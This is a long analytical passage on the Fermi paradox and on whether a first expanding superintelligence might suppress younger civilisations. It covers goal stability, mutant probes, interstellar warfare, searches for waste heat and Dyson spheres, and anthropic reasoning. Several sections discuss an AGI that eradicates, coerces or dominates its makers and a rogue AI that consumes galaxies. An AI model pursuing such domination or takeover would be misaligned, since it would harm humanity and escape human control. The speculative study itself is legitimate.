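Digital machines have an advantage here, because they can store their goals as data and repair any damage to that data. Suppose a colony keeps several copies of a one-gigabyte file that states its goals, and each bit in each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of damage per century. Once a century, the colony compares the copies and sets each bit to the majority value. With five copies, about 79,000 bits would still be wrong after the first comparison. With 21 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit after a million years would be about a quarter of 1 per cent.

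Colonies could also check each other. Neighbours 10 light years apart could compare their files every few decades, and sound colonies would surround a faulty one long before news of the fault reached the capital.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives two more reasons to expect stability. New technology often upsets the distribution of power, but this would stop once a civilisation had invented every major technology. Advanced AI would also make better predictions, so those in power would be less likely to lose power by mistake. If this is right, a first power would be least stable early on, when it has few colonies and they are close together.

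These arguments make it plausible that the colonies would preserve the wording of their goals. But they would still have to apply that wording to situations its author never imagined, and different colonies might apply it differently.

### Why colonies might drift apart

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no agent could stay unified after taking over its surroundings. One reason is that a successful agent changes the world its values refer to. The essay's example is liberty, which it describes as a much less clear idea in America today than in the eighteenth century, partly because the country succeeded in pursuing it. A superintelligence would change its surroundings far more. If a first power ordered its colonies to suppress rival societies, colonies thousands of light years apart would have to decide separately whether the order covered a hive of clever insects, a machine that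 had outlived its builders or a neighbouring colony that had begun to behave strangely.

The essay's second argument is political. Any large power needs specialised parts, such as armies, industries and intelligence services, and these compete for resources even if they share the same ultimate values. An outside enemy gives them a reason to cooperate. According to Palladium, if the power had no rivals, each part would seek independence, leading to occasional war.

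How well this applies to copies of a machine depends on the machine's goal. If the goal is to have as many gardens as possible anywhere in the Galaxy, a colony gains nothing by taking rock that another colony would also have used for gardens. If each copy's goal is its own survival and rule, even identical copies are rivals from the start. A careful designer would choose the first kind of goal, but colonies that kept more resources for themselves or launched more probes would tend to leave more descendants. Palladium observes that the only strongly stable values we know of are those that come directly from a system's need to survive and spread.

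Palladium also cites mathematics as evidence that stable goals are impossible. The theorems of Gödel and Löb limit what a consistent formal system can prove about its own reliability, so a machine that relied on formal proof would have trouble showing that a successor with the same reasoning could be trusted. Palladium adds that researchers have failed to design an agent with provably stable goals. This evidence is too weak for the conclusion, since people trust aircraft and banking software without such proofs, and the 21 copies of the file need only be reliable. The problem is more serious for a colony that redesigns itself, because comparing files can't show whether the new version will apply its goals as the old one did.

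A power could forbid its colonies to redesign themselves, but they would then be less able to deal with new dangers. If it allowed them to adapt, small differences could add up. Suppose each colony differs slightly and at random from the one that founded it. After 10,000 hops, the typical difference between the first colony and the last would be 100 times the difference between neighbours, because random differences add up as the square root of the number of steps. Colonies at opposite edges of the Galaxy might therefore differ greatly, even if each closely resembled its neighbours. The power could limit this by making colonies compare themselves with the original version as well as with their neighbours.

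### When faulty probes take over

To model mutant probes that prey on normal ones, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, adapted the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. If *x* is the number of original probes and *y* is the number of mutants, the numbers change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = (α − *B*)*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = (*A* − γ)*y* + δ*xy* + *Bx*.

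Original probes multiply at rate α, turn into mutants at the much smaller rate *B*, and lose β*xy* to mutants that eat them. Mutants gain δ*xy* from eating originals. They also use ordinary rock to multiply at rate *A*, which is higher than their death rate γ.

The mutants therefore keep multiplying however few originals are left. Once *y* exceeds (α − *B*)/β, the originals lose probes faster than they build them, and their number falls towards zero. The total number of probes continues to grow, but eventually almost all of them are mutants. Chen and colleagues expect this to happen repeatedly, with new mutants replacing the old ones.

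They were asking whether mutation could explain why we see no probes in our sky, and concluded that it could not. For a first power, their result would mean losing the Galaxy and would make some of their design advice unsuitable. They warn against a "kill code" that stops a probe from feeding once it no longer recognises its own kind, partly because a fault in this linked system might produce predators that eat only original probes and so keep the total number of probes down. That advice is sensible for someone who wants as many probes as possible, but a first power might accept fewer probes if the survivors obeyed it.

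The mutants win partly because Chen and colleagues define the predator as whichever side benefits from an encounter, so the originals, as prey, can't win on balance. If originals instead hunted mutants and destroyed ρ*xy* of them, with ρ greater than δ, then apart from new mutations, mutants would increase only if *x* were below (*A* − γ)/(ρ − δ). The first few mutants in a galaxy full of loyal machines would probably face far more originals than that, so the power's best chance is to recognise mutants while they are rare.

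In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019), mutant probes can eat only other probes, and neither population wipes out the other. Forgan simulated a network of 500 stars that exchange both kinds of probe. At first the two populations rose and fell in turn, with a period of about 9 million years, but they usually settled down. Settling took up to 400 million years when few probes moved between stars. With his standard values, the equations give about 1,000 original probes per star, a twentieth of the number its resources could support. The first power's probes would remain throughout such a galaxy but would permanently share it with the mutants.

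Original probes at the front can outrun most mutants. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* points out that even mutants that stopped less often to copy themselves could overtake the front in only one direction. This protects the originals only while they have new stars to reach. A mutant line that began near the home system 100,000 years after the first launch and spread at the same speed would reach the edge of the Galaxy 100,000 years after the originals had run out of new stars.

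A young society might be no safer in a divided galaxy. Colonies that disagreed about almost everything else might still follow the same original order to suppress newcomers. If they also disagreed about suppressing newcomers, the society's fate would depend mainly on which colony was nearest.

### When two expanding powers meet

If a second power starts to expand before the first arrives, the two will eventually meet. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) models such meetings on an intergalactic scale. It assumes that both powers expand at the same constant speed, that whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that they neither fight nor share. It does not consider whether they might merge their goals.

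The same geometry applies inside one galaxy. Suppose two powers arise 60,000 light years apart and expand at 5 per cent of light speed, and the first has a lead of 400,000 years. It has already spread 20,000 light years when the second begins. They each cover half of the remaining 40,000 light years, so the border lies 40,000 light years from the first power's home and 20,000 from the second's. If the lead had been more than 1.2 million years, the first would have reached the second's home before the second began to expand.

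Olson was mainly interested in a young civilisation that sees another begin to expand far away. By the time the light arrives, the other's ships have been travelling too. If the two are 3 billion light years apart and the ships travel at 90 per cent of light speed, the ships have already covered nine tenths of the distance. Olson's formula gives these results for the younger civilisation, if it starts to expand at once:

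| Speed of both powers | Final volume, in cubes a billion light years on each side | Share of what it could have had alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 290 | 55% |
| 60% | 1,150 | 27% |
| 75% | 1,350 | 16% |
| 90% | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 120 | 0.6% |

Up to about 75 per cent of light speed, faster ships help the younger civilisation by letting it reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries them away. Above that speed, the older power's lead matters more. The distance between them matters surprisingly little. At most speeds, the younger civilisation's final volume differs by less than a factor of two between a rival just outside our own supercluster and one 8 billion light years away.

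A civilisation that sees two others may be enclosed by them. If both are 3 billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, it will meet a border in every direction once ships travel faster than about 76 per cent of light speed. If they are on opposite sides of the sky, 29 per cent is enough.

Olson assumes that borders are stable. Whether a real border would last depends on whether either power could gain by attacking across it. The later "grabby aliens" model also uses expanding domains, to estimate how common they are.

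### Attack and defence between stars

The podcast host Rob Wiblin has presented an analysis of whether mature civilisations would settle into a peaceful patchwork or remain at war. Known physics gives some guidance, unless someone finds a way to travel faster than light.

A laser gives no warning because its light arrives at the same time as any news of the attack. But an attacker 10 light years away sees the target as it was 10 years earlier, and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict the target's movement over 20 years. This is easy for a planet, but a space habitat that changed its velocity by 500 metres per second soon after the light the attacker sees had left it could be anywhere within about 300 million kilometres of its predicted position. A beam wide enough to be sure of hitting it would be slightly weaker than sunlight at the Earth, even if it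 carried the entire output of a star like the Sun.

Beams also spread out. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a critique of the analysis that Wiblin presented, claims that the analysis gets this spreading wrong by ten orders of magnitude, but accepts that the conclusion may still hold. Spreading matters much more between galaxies than between neighbouring stars. An infrared laser 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot about 95 kilometres across at 10 light years, but about 24 million kilometres across at the distance of Andromeda.

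A fast projectile can correct its aim as it approaches, but it travels more slowly than the light from its own launch. If the defender sees the launch, it has

*d*(1/*v* − 1)

years of warning, where *d* is the distance in light years and *v* is the projectile's speed as a fraction of light speed. From 10 light years away, that is 90 years at a tenth of light speed and 10 years at half. At 99 per cent of light speed it is only 37 days. The defender doesn't have to destroy the projectile. If it pushes a projectile travelling at a tenth of light speed sideways by one metre per second when it is a light month away, the projectile will miss by some 26,000 kilometres, unless it can steer back. The defender's advantage therefore shrinks as projectiles get faster or harder to see.

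Invasion is harder still. The ships need extra fuel to brake, and braking sends bright exhaust towards the defender. The invaders must then build industry in a system where the defender already controls the asteroids, the factories and most of the starlight.

A defender therefore probably has the advantage if it is as advanced as the attacker and has scattered its people and machines among many moving habitats. A surprise attack could still destroy whatever stayed in a predictable orbit. But the attacker would struggle to take and hold the system, and the survivors could strike back.

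Forethought suggests that if star systems were this easy to defend, the distribution of power could become permanent. A first power that reached a rival too late might never be able to remove it. The same advantage would protect the first power's own colonies if they rebelled. Its capital could not easily reconquer a system that had the same technology and centuries to prepare, so its rule would depend much more on shared goals than on force.

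A young society has none of these defences. It lives on one planet in a predictable orbit, and it may not recognise an attack until the attack has begun. A laser with three billionths of the Sun's output, spread over the whole face of the Earth, would deliver more than six times as much energy as sunlight does. Like a radio reply, the beam would arrive before any ship sent at the same time. A power might therefore be able to destroy every young society near its outposts long after it had lost control of those outposts.

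## What the quiet sky and our own survival show

A power that reached and suppressed every society with radio would have suppressed ours. Humans have used radio for more than a century, and nobody appears to have interfered. Perhaps no such power exists within range, or one exists but doesn't suppress societies like ours. A power may also have sent machines that haven't arrived yet. At a tenth of light speed, only a craft from within about 9 light years could have reached us by now in response to our signals.

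| Explanation | In the sky | In the Solar System |
|---|---|---|
| No power within range | Only natural stars and galaxies | No foreign machines |
| A tolerant power | Waste heat if it uses a lot of energy, otherwise nothing | Perhaps monitors that keep quiet |
| A suppressor that has not arrived | Altered stars or galaxies, unless its ships travel at nearly the speed of light | Nothing yet |
| A suppressor with monitors everywhere | Perhaps nothing | A monitor, and probably an attack soon after our first broadcasts |

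### Waste heat from other galaxies

Any machine that uses energy eventually gives it off as heat. Collectors that absorbed starlight and ran at about room temperature would glow most brightly at an infrared wavelength of about 10 micrometres. If a civilisation used most of the starlight in its galaxy, the galaxy would look dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. Astronomers call such a civilisation Type III, after a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

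By Hart's reasoning, a spacefaring species fills its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so most galaxies should be either full or empty. The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looks for full ones by the waste heat their civilisations would give off. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports a search of about 100,000 galaxies in images from WISE, an infrared space telescope. None turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared that they could be converting more than half. Even those 50 probably have natural explanations, because dust around young stars also absorbs starlight and gives it off as heat.

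If a search of *N* randomly chosen galaxies would detect any such civilisation but finds none, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than 3/*N* of all galaxies have one. For a search of 100,000 galaxies, that limit is about one in 33,000.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set tighter limits on waste heat from 19,617 galaxies. They counted all of a galaxy's light at the longer infrared wavelengths as possible waste heat from machines, which gives a safe upper limit. For a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, the typical limit was between 1.7 and 2.9 per cent of its starlight. They concluded that at most one galaxy in about 6,200 could be turning starlight equal to 21 per cent or more of the Milky Way's output into room-temperature heat.

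That conclusion is flawed because Huang and colleagues divide 3 by the number of galaxies whose limits fall below the 21 per cent threshold, and a galaxy that really gave off so much waste heat would have a limit above the threshold and not be counted. By their figures, about 1,000 of the galaxies, or 5 per cent, had limits above it. Dust probably accounts for nearly all of them, but the method can't confirm this. They also removed galaxies whose colours suggested a bright central black hole or a burst of star formation, although a Type III civilisation could produce similar colours.

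A slower method can separate waste heat from dust. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black hole of 129 galaxies, using brightness measurements in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. Collectors must remove as much energy from a galaxy's starlight as they add in the infrared, so the model has to balance the two. When the researchers added artificial waste heat to copies of the data, they could detect it in galaxies with little star formation if it amounted to 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. The model explained the light of all 129 real galaxies without any waste heat. From this they calculated that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain collectors that capture a quarter of the starlight.

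Their typical upper limit for quiet galaxies without a dominant black hole was much lower, at 0.3 per cent. This is well below the level at which they could detect the artificial heat, so it probably depends more on the details of the model, and 4 to 5 per cent is the safer guide.

These searches are less sensitive to cold machines. A colder computer needs less energy per operation, so an efficient civilisation might radiate at wavelengths that WISE couldn't detect. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by B. C. Lacki that found no extremely cold, completely enclosed galaxy among about three million, but would have missed a partly enclosed one. *Slysh haloes* (2026) recommends looking for cold waste heat around nearby stars, which nobody has yet done thoroughly.

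A power might also use very little energy. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) includes a scenario in which a society spreads across its planetary system but uses only as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. If every star in a galaxy had such a society, together they would use about one two-billionth of the galaxy's starlight, millions of times less than even the 0.3 per cent limit.

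A network of monitors would use even less energy. In a galaxy like ours, 100 billion monitors using a megawatt each would give off heat about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> times too faint to reach that limit. The waste-heat results are therefore strong evidence against powers that fill galaxies to use their energy, as Berezin's rogue AI would, but they provide almost no evidence about a power that suppresses others for its own security and otherwise leaves their stars alone.

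Radio searches of other galaxies can detect only extremely powerful transmitters. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) reports no signals from 1,317 galaxies, but the telescope could have detected only transmitters of about 10<sup>22</sup> watts or more, roughly 500 million times the effective power of the Arecibo radar.

### Dyson-sphere candidates

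Astronomers can look for smaller projects around individual stars in our own galaxy. Project Hephaistos searches for Dyson spheres, a general name for Dyson swarms and similar structures. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began with about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). About 320,000 were bright enough at the longer infrared wavelengths to test. The researchers compared each of these with 220,745 models of stars surrounded by collectors that captured at least a tenth of the light. About 11,000 stars fitted a model. The researchers then removed stars in dusty nebulae, poor measurements and blended images, which left seven candidates, all small red stars called M dwarfs.

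The main doubt was whether the infrared light came from the stars. WISE's images are so blurred at the longer wavelengths that a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like part of it. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G and suggested that background galaxies might explain all seven candidates. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) then examined the source near G and found that it was a galaxy with an active black hole, more than five arcseconds from the star.

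By 2026 the project had found three more candidates, making ten. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the infrared light was centred on each star. It found strong evidence of contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only D and I showed no obvious sign of it. James Webb Space Telescope observations in *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) have since shown that galaxies about one arcsecond from D and E produce nearly all the excess infrared light. D had also looked clean in the earlier check, so the clean result for I is weak evidence that I is different.

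Zackrisson and colleagues also identified a selection effect in the original search. The 2024 paper had estimated how often a background galaxy would contaminate a star that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But some of those stars may have been detectable only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applying the same contamination rate to all five million stars would give about 60 contaminated stars instead of two or three. That figure is too high, because the search would have rejected many of the galaxies for other reasons.

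Even if all ten candidates are natural, this rules out very little. Five million stars are only about one in 20,000 of the stars in the Galaxy, and a power could leave nearly all the Galaxy's stars uncovered.

### Monitors in the Solar System

A suppressor with monitors everywhere would have one in the Solar System, so searching here is the most direct test. Astronomers have searched very little of the Solar System for small machines. Present-day radar could find a large, reflective satellite only within about 0.14 times the Earth–Sun distance, a range that covers a ten-millionth of the volume inside Neptune's orbit. If Freitas's 500-tonne replicator had the density of rock, it would be about seven metres across, and in the asteroid belt it would be hard to tell from a boulder when viewed from Earth. A monitor would be easier to find if it transmitted, but it would not need to while dormant.

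Probes could be much smaller than that. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* describes researcher Sergey Ivliev's "quiet expansion" hypothesis, in which cautious machines send ten-kilogram backups to other stars to protect against disaster at home. Launching one at 1 per cent of light speed would take about as much energy as a large power station produces in half a day. According to Live Science, if such backups take few resources and we find none nearby, either we are among the first civilisations able to send them or very few civilisations get that far. No search so far could have found a ten-kilogram object in most of the Solar System, so it is too early to draw that conclusion.

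Earth's history is better evidence. Life has existed here for at least 3.5 billion years, long enough for a front moving at 5 per cent of light speed to cross the Galaxy 1,750 times, yet nobody has sterilised the planet or taken it apart. This counts against the existence of powers that remove life wherever they find it and of settlers who use every planet, but not of a power that ignores living planets until they produce radio signals.

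### Updating on our survival

Suppose that, before considering our survival, someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that no power is in range, a 25 per cent chance of a tolerant power, and a 25 per cent chance of a suppressor with monitors everywhere. Suppose also that, if there is a suppressor, a society has a 1 per cent chance of surviving its first century of using radio. We can leave out nuclear war and other dangers if they are equally likely in all three cases.

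To update these probabilities, multiply each by the chance of survival in that case, then divide by the total. For the suppressor this gives

(0.25 × 0.01) / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.01) = 0.0025 / 0.7525 ≈ 0.0033.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of surviving a century | After, if survival is evidence | After, if survival is not evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No power in range | 50% | 100% | 66.4% | 50% |
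| Tolerant power | 25% | 100% | 33.2% | 25% |
| Suppressor with monitors everywhere | 25% | 1% | 0.3% | 25% |

Our survival makes this suppressor very unlikely, but it doesn't help us decide between an empty region and a tolerant power. An empty region is twice as probable as a tolerant power both before and after we take our survival into account.

The calculation also applies only to a suppressor that responds quickly to radio signals. If the nearest craft were 100 light years away, or the monitors were waiting for our first starship, we would expect to have survived the century anyway. If half of the 25 per cent assigned to a suppressor went to cases like these, the total for all suppressors would fall only to about 14 per cent.

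### Whether survival counts as evidence

The last column of the table reflects the objection that only a society that has survived can ask why it did. We would therefore find that we had survived whichever hypothesis was true. The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of selection effect with a fishing net. If the net has a two-inch mesh, every fish in the catch will be longer than two inches, so the fisherman cannot learn from the catch whether the sea contains smaller ones.

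The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests the opposite. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss, because his survival is far more likely if they did.

Our century of radio is more like the firing squad case than the net case. The prisoner was alive before the shots and could predict what would happen if the marksmen meant to kill him. Similarly, a radio listener in the 1920s who believed in a suppressor with monitors everywhere should have expected disaster within a lifetime, and that prediction failed. For most of Earth's history, nobody existed to make such a prediction, so it is less clear how much we can learn from the planet's escape from sterilisation for billions of years.

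Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who ever actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses that put more observers in your position.

Suppose 1,000 radio societies arise under each hypothesis. All 1,000 reach their second century of radio if there is no power or a tolerant one, but only ten do if there is a suppressor. The self-indication rule weights each hypothesis by the number of societies in our position, so the suppressor's prior probability is weighted a hundredth as heavily as the others'. This gives the suppressor a probability of 0.3 per cent, the same as the ordinary update.

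The self-sampling rule can give almost any answer, depending on the reference class. If the class contains all societies that ever build transmitters, a random member has a 1 per cent chance of surviving if the suppressor exists, and the probability of a suppressor is again 0.3 per cent. If the class contains only societies that have reached their second century, every member has survived and the probability stays at 25 per cent.

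The probability of a suppressor can even rise if the reference class is everyone who ever lives in a radio society, with equal populations in every century. Suppose that societies left alone last 1,000 centuries, but the suppressor destroys its ten survivors after their second century. About one person in 100 then lives in a second century, compared with one in 1,000 without a suppressor. Finding ourselves in a second century would therefore raise the suppressor's probability to about 77 per cent. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that we are probably not among the very earliest of all people, so there may not be many more to come.

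The self-indication rule cancels the doomsday argument, because a hypothesis gains as much probability from having more people as it loses from making an early position like ours less typical. Critics object that the rule favours any theory with an enormous number of observers, even one with little other evidence. Neither rule has won general acceptance. The prisoner's reasoning still seems right when applied to the past century, though, since he can see that a prediction has failed without deciding which strangers belong in his reference class.

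### Berezin's claim that we are first

Berezin argues that if the first life to travel between stars always eradicates its competitors, the only explanation for our existence is the anthropic principle, by which observers can find themselves only where observers can exist. He concludes that we are the first to arrive and will most likely be the last to leave.

Even if he is right about eradication, we could be alive because the first power hasn't reached us yet. By his figures, life spreading at close to the speed of light would need about 100,000 years to fill the Galaxy and 500 million years to fill our supercluster. If nobody has arrived, we are probably first in the Galaxy, but a power elsewhere in the supercluster could have started hundreds of millions of years before us.

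Berezin also claims that his solution needs no controversial assumptions, but it assumes that the first power *necessarily* eradicates everyone else. Our survival is evidence that we are first, as he concludes, but it is also evidence against that assumption, because an earlier power may exist and be less determined to destroy others than he thinks. "Last to leave" is a separate prediction about how we will treat others, and our survival so far does not support it.

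### Grabby aliens

In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues published a mathematical model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new societies from arising there. The model has three parameters. The first is a power *n*, related to the number of very unlikely steps evolution must complete to produce a technological society. They estimated it from the history of life on Earth. The second sets how often grabby civilisations appear in a given volume of space, and they estimated it by assuming that our own date is typical of when such civilisations arise. The third is the speed of expansion, which they estimated from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations.

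In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the reasoning behind *n*, the number of unlikely steps. These might include the origin of life, multicellular organisms or language. Evolution searches at random for each step and usually runs out of time. The chance of completing all *n* steps within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*, as long as that chance is small. On the rare planets that succeed, the last step tends to come late, with an average of 1/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period left. Life on Earth has lasted about 3.5 billion years and has perhaps another billion before the Sun boils the oceans. Having a billion years left out of 4.5 billion fits three or four unlikely steps.

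The same formula makes it puzzling that we appeared so early, when the universe is less than 14 billion years old. With four hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would have 10,000 times the chance of producing a society like ours. Dwarf stars will shine for trillions of years, so if their planets are suitable for life, nearly all technological societies should appear far in the future.

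Hanson's explanation is that grabby civilisations will eventually occupy most of the universe, and after that no new society will be able to arise independently, however long dwarf stars shine. Any society that does arise independently must therefore appear early. This explanation is weaker if planets around dwarf stars are usually uninhabitable, because appearing early would then be less surprising.

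Aaronson points out that Hanson doesn't explain why we are not members of an expanding civilisation. If such civilisations are coming, they may contain trillions of times as many minds as societies like ours. Hanson takes it as given that our experience is human-like and explains the other facts from there. In effect he restricts the reference class to observers like us, and someone who chose a wider class might find our position as puzzling as before.

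### Why we might not see them coming

Aaronson's title refers to how a fast expansion, like a projectile, gives little warning. A power that sets out from *d* light years away at a fraction *v* of light speed gives *d*(1/*v* − 1) years of warning.

The chance of seeing such a power before it arrives is also small. Suppose many powers began expanding *t* years ago from points scattered evenly through space, with ships travelling at a fraction *v* of the speed of light. Light has reached us from those within *t* light years, and ships from those within *vt* light years. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, then among the powers whose light has reached us, the share whose ships have not is 1 − *v*³.

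| Speed of expansion | Share visible but not yet here | Warning from a billion light years away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 88% | 1 billion years |
| 90% | 27% | 111 million years |
| 99% | 3% | 10 million years |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 1 million years |

If ships travel at 99 per cent of light speed, 97 per cent of the civilisations whose light could have reached us would have already arrived. Our failure to see any grabby civilisations is therefore strong evidence against slow ones but much weaker evidence against fast ones. The same applies to the waste-heat surveys, which show galaxies as they were when their light left them.

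One of Aaronson's readers objected that Hanson's model does little to explain the silence within our own galaxy. Hanson supposes that a civilisation needs about ten million years to reach the limits of its technology. That is short compared with the time it takes to travel between distant clusters of galaxies, but it is a hundred times as long as light takes to cross the Milky Way, so we should have had plenty of time to notice a neighbour. The model avoids this problem only if grabby civilisations are so rare that most galaxies never produce one.

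Another reader asked how we would know if we were already inside one of these expanding regions, since its rulers might keep us in a zoo. The model can't rule this out, because it assumes that grabby civilisations noticeably change the regions they occupy, and the low-energy network of monitors described above would not cause noticeable changes.

Like Hart's colonists, Hanson's civilisations suppress newcomers by occupying their planets, so radio plays no part. Hanson's model also doesn't depend on a single first power, because each civilisation is first in its own region and the regions grow until they meet.

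### An empty galaxy may be no surprise

All these arguments try to explain why no other civilisation is here, assuming that one should be. Naudé (2023) states this assumption in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, where he considers it almost impossible, given the number of planets in the universe, that ours is the only civilisation. He suggests that the lack of any evidence of an alien superintelligence may confirm how dangerous one would be.

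Sandberg, Drexler and Ord think such expectations come from mishandling uncertainty. Users of the Drake equation usually pick a single best guess for each factor and multiply the guesses. But some of the factors, including the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The average number of civilisations can then be large even when there is a good chance that there are none.

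Suppose the Galaxy has ten billion suitable planets. The chance that a given planet produces a radio society is either one in ten million or one in 10<sup>15</sup>, and we think both equally likely. In the first case we would expect about 1,000 societies, and in the second there would almost certainly be none. The average is 500, yet there is a 50 per cent chance that the Galaxy has none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did a similar calculation with wide ranges for every factor, drawn from the scientific literature, and found a substantial chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and perhaps in the observable universe.

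Their result removes much of the need for a suppressor, though it doesn't identify which step is unlikely and can't show that the Galaxy is empty. If empty galaxies are common even without a suppressor, someone who thought one was needed to explain the silence should give the first row of the table more than 50 per cent. If that row gets 90 per cent and each of the other rows gets 5 per cent, the suppressor would remain at 5 per cent even if our survival were given no weight as evidence.

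Naudé gives two reasons to expect an alien superintelligence to be dangerous, and they predict different observations. The dark forest, in which civilisations hide, predicts a silent sky. A race to colonise the Galaxy before rivals do should produce engineered stars and galaxies, which astronomers have not found. The silence therefore favours the dark forest over the race, but an empty galaxy would also explain it.

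### Does silence imply a dominating AI?

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 forum post, argues that either humanity is first or something prevents civilisations like ours from having a large effect on their galaxies. The post accepts that we may be early but says it is much harder to argue that we are first. The alternative is a "large-footprint filter", which can leave a civilisation alive as long as it stays small.

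The author proposes that the filter is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Large-scale industry in space would need enormous amounts of computing, and a civilisation with enough for that would build AGI before it expanded, because AGI offers a more immediate economic reward. Humans are very unlikely to limit their own expansion for long, so if AGI is the filter, it must limit their expansion for them. It could eradicate its makers, persuade them to stay small, or force them to. Persuasion would have to work on everyone, forever. Eradication would require a machine willing to kill its makers but content to stay small. The author therefore considers coercion the most likely, and takes the silence as evidence against futures in which AI helps people pursue their own ambitions without ruling them.

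One reader replied that we see no large machine civilisations either, so whether machines dominate their makers is a separate question. The machines might destroy themselves and their surroundings, or keep a low profile because they fear others or because their efficient technology needs little energy. Our searches might also be too poor to find them. The author answered that without domination, the silence needs two explanations, one for the biological civilisations and one for their machines. A single dominant machine with consistent preferences would account for both. The reader then pointed out that biological beings are badly suited to long journeys and would have to be heavily re-engineered for them. If so, it is easy to explain why they stay at home, and domination loses most of the advantage the author claims for it as an explanation.

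The argument also works only if every dominating AGI prefers a small footprint. If even one wanted the energy of its galaxy, it could expand faster than its makers could, which is Hart's point about exceptions. The author suggests that an AGI might regard open-ended expansion as dangerous or immoral, but gives no reason why machines built by unrelated species should agree. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, which sets out Ivliev's hypothesis, at least offers a common motive. Machines that expand only to protect themselves against disaster have no use for a whole galaxy's starlight, and they can stay quiet without dominating anyone. The paper presents this as a guide for searches, not as a complete solution to the Fermi paradox.

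If the forum post were right, it would count against most versions of the first-superintelligence conjecture. Each AGI would hold back its own makers and then stay small, so it would never reach civilisations around other stars. The exception is the version in which a single old power enforces the same limit on everyone. That version would require only one power to prefer staying small, rather than thousands of AGIs that happened to agree, but it would also require monitors near every young civilisation, including ours.
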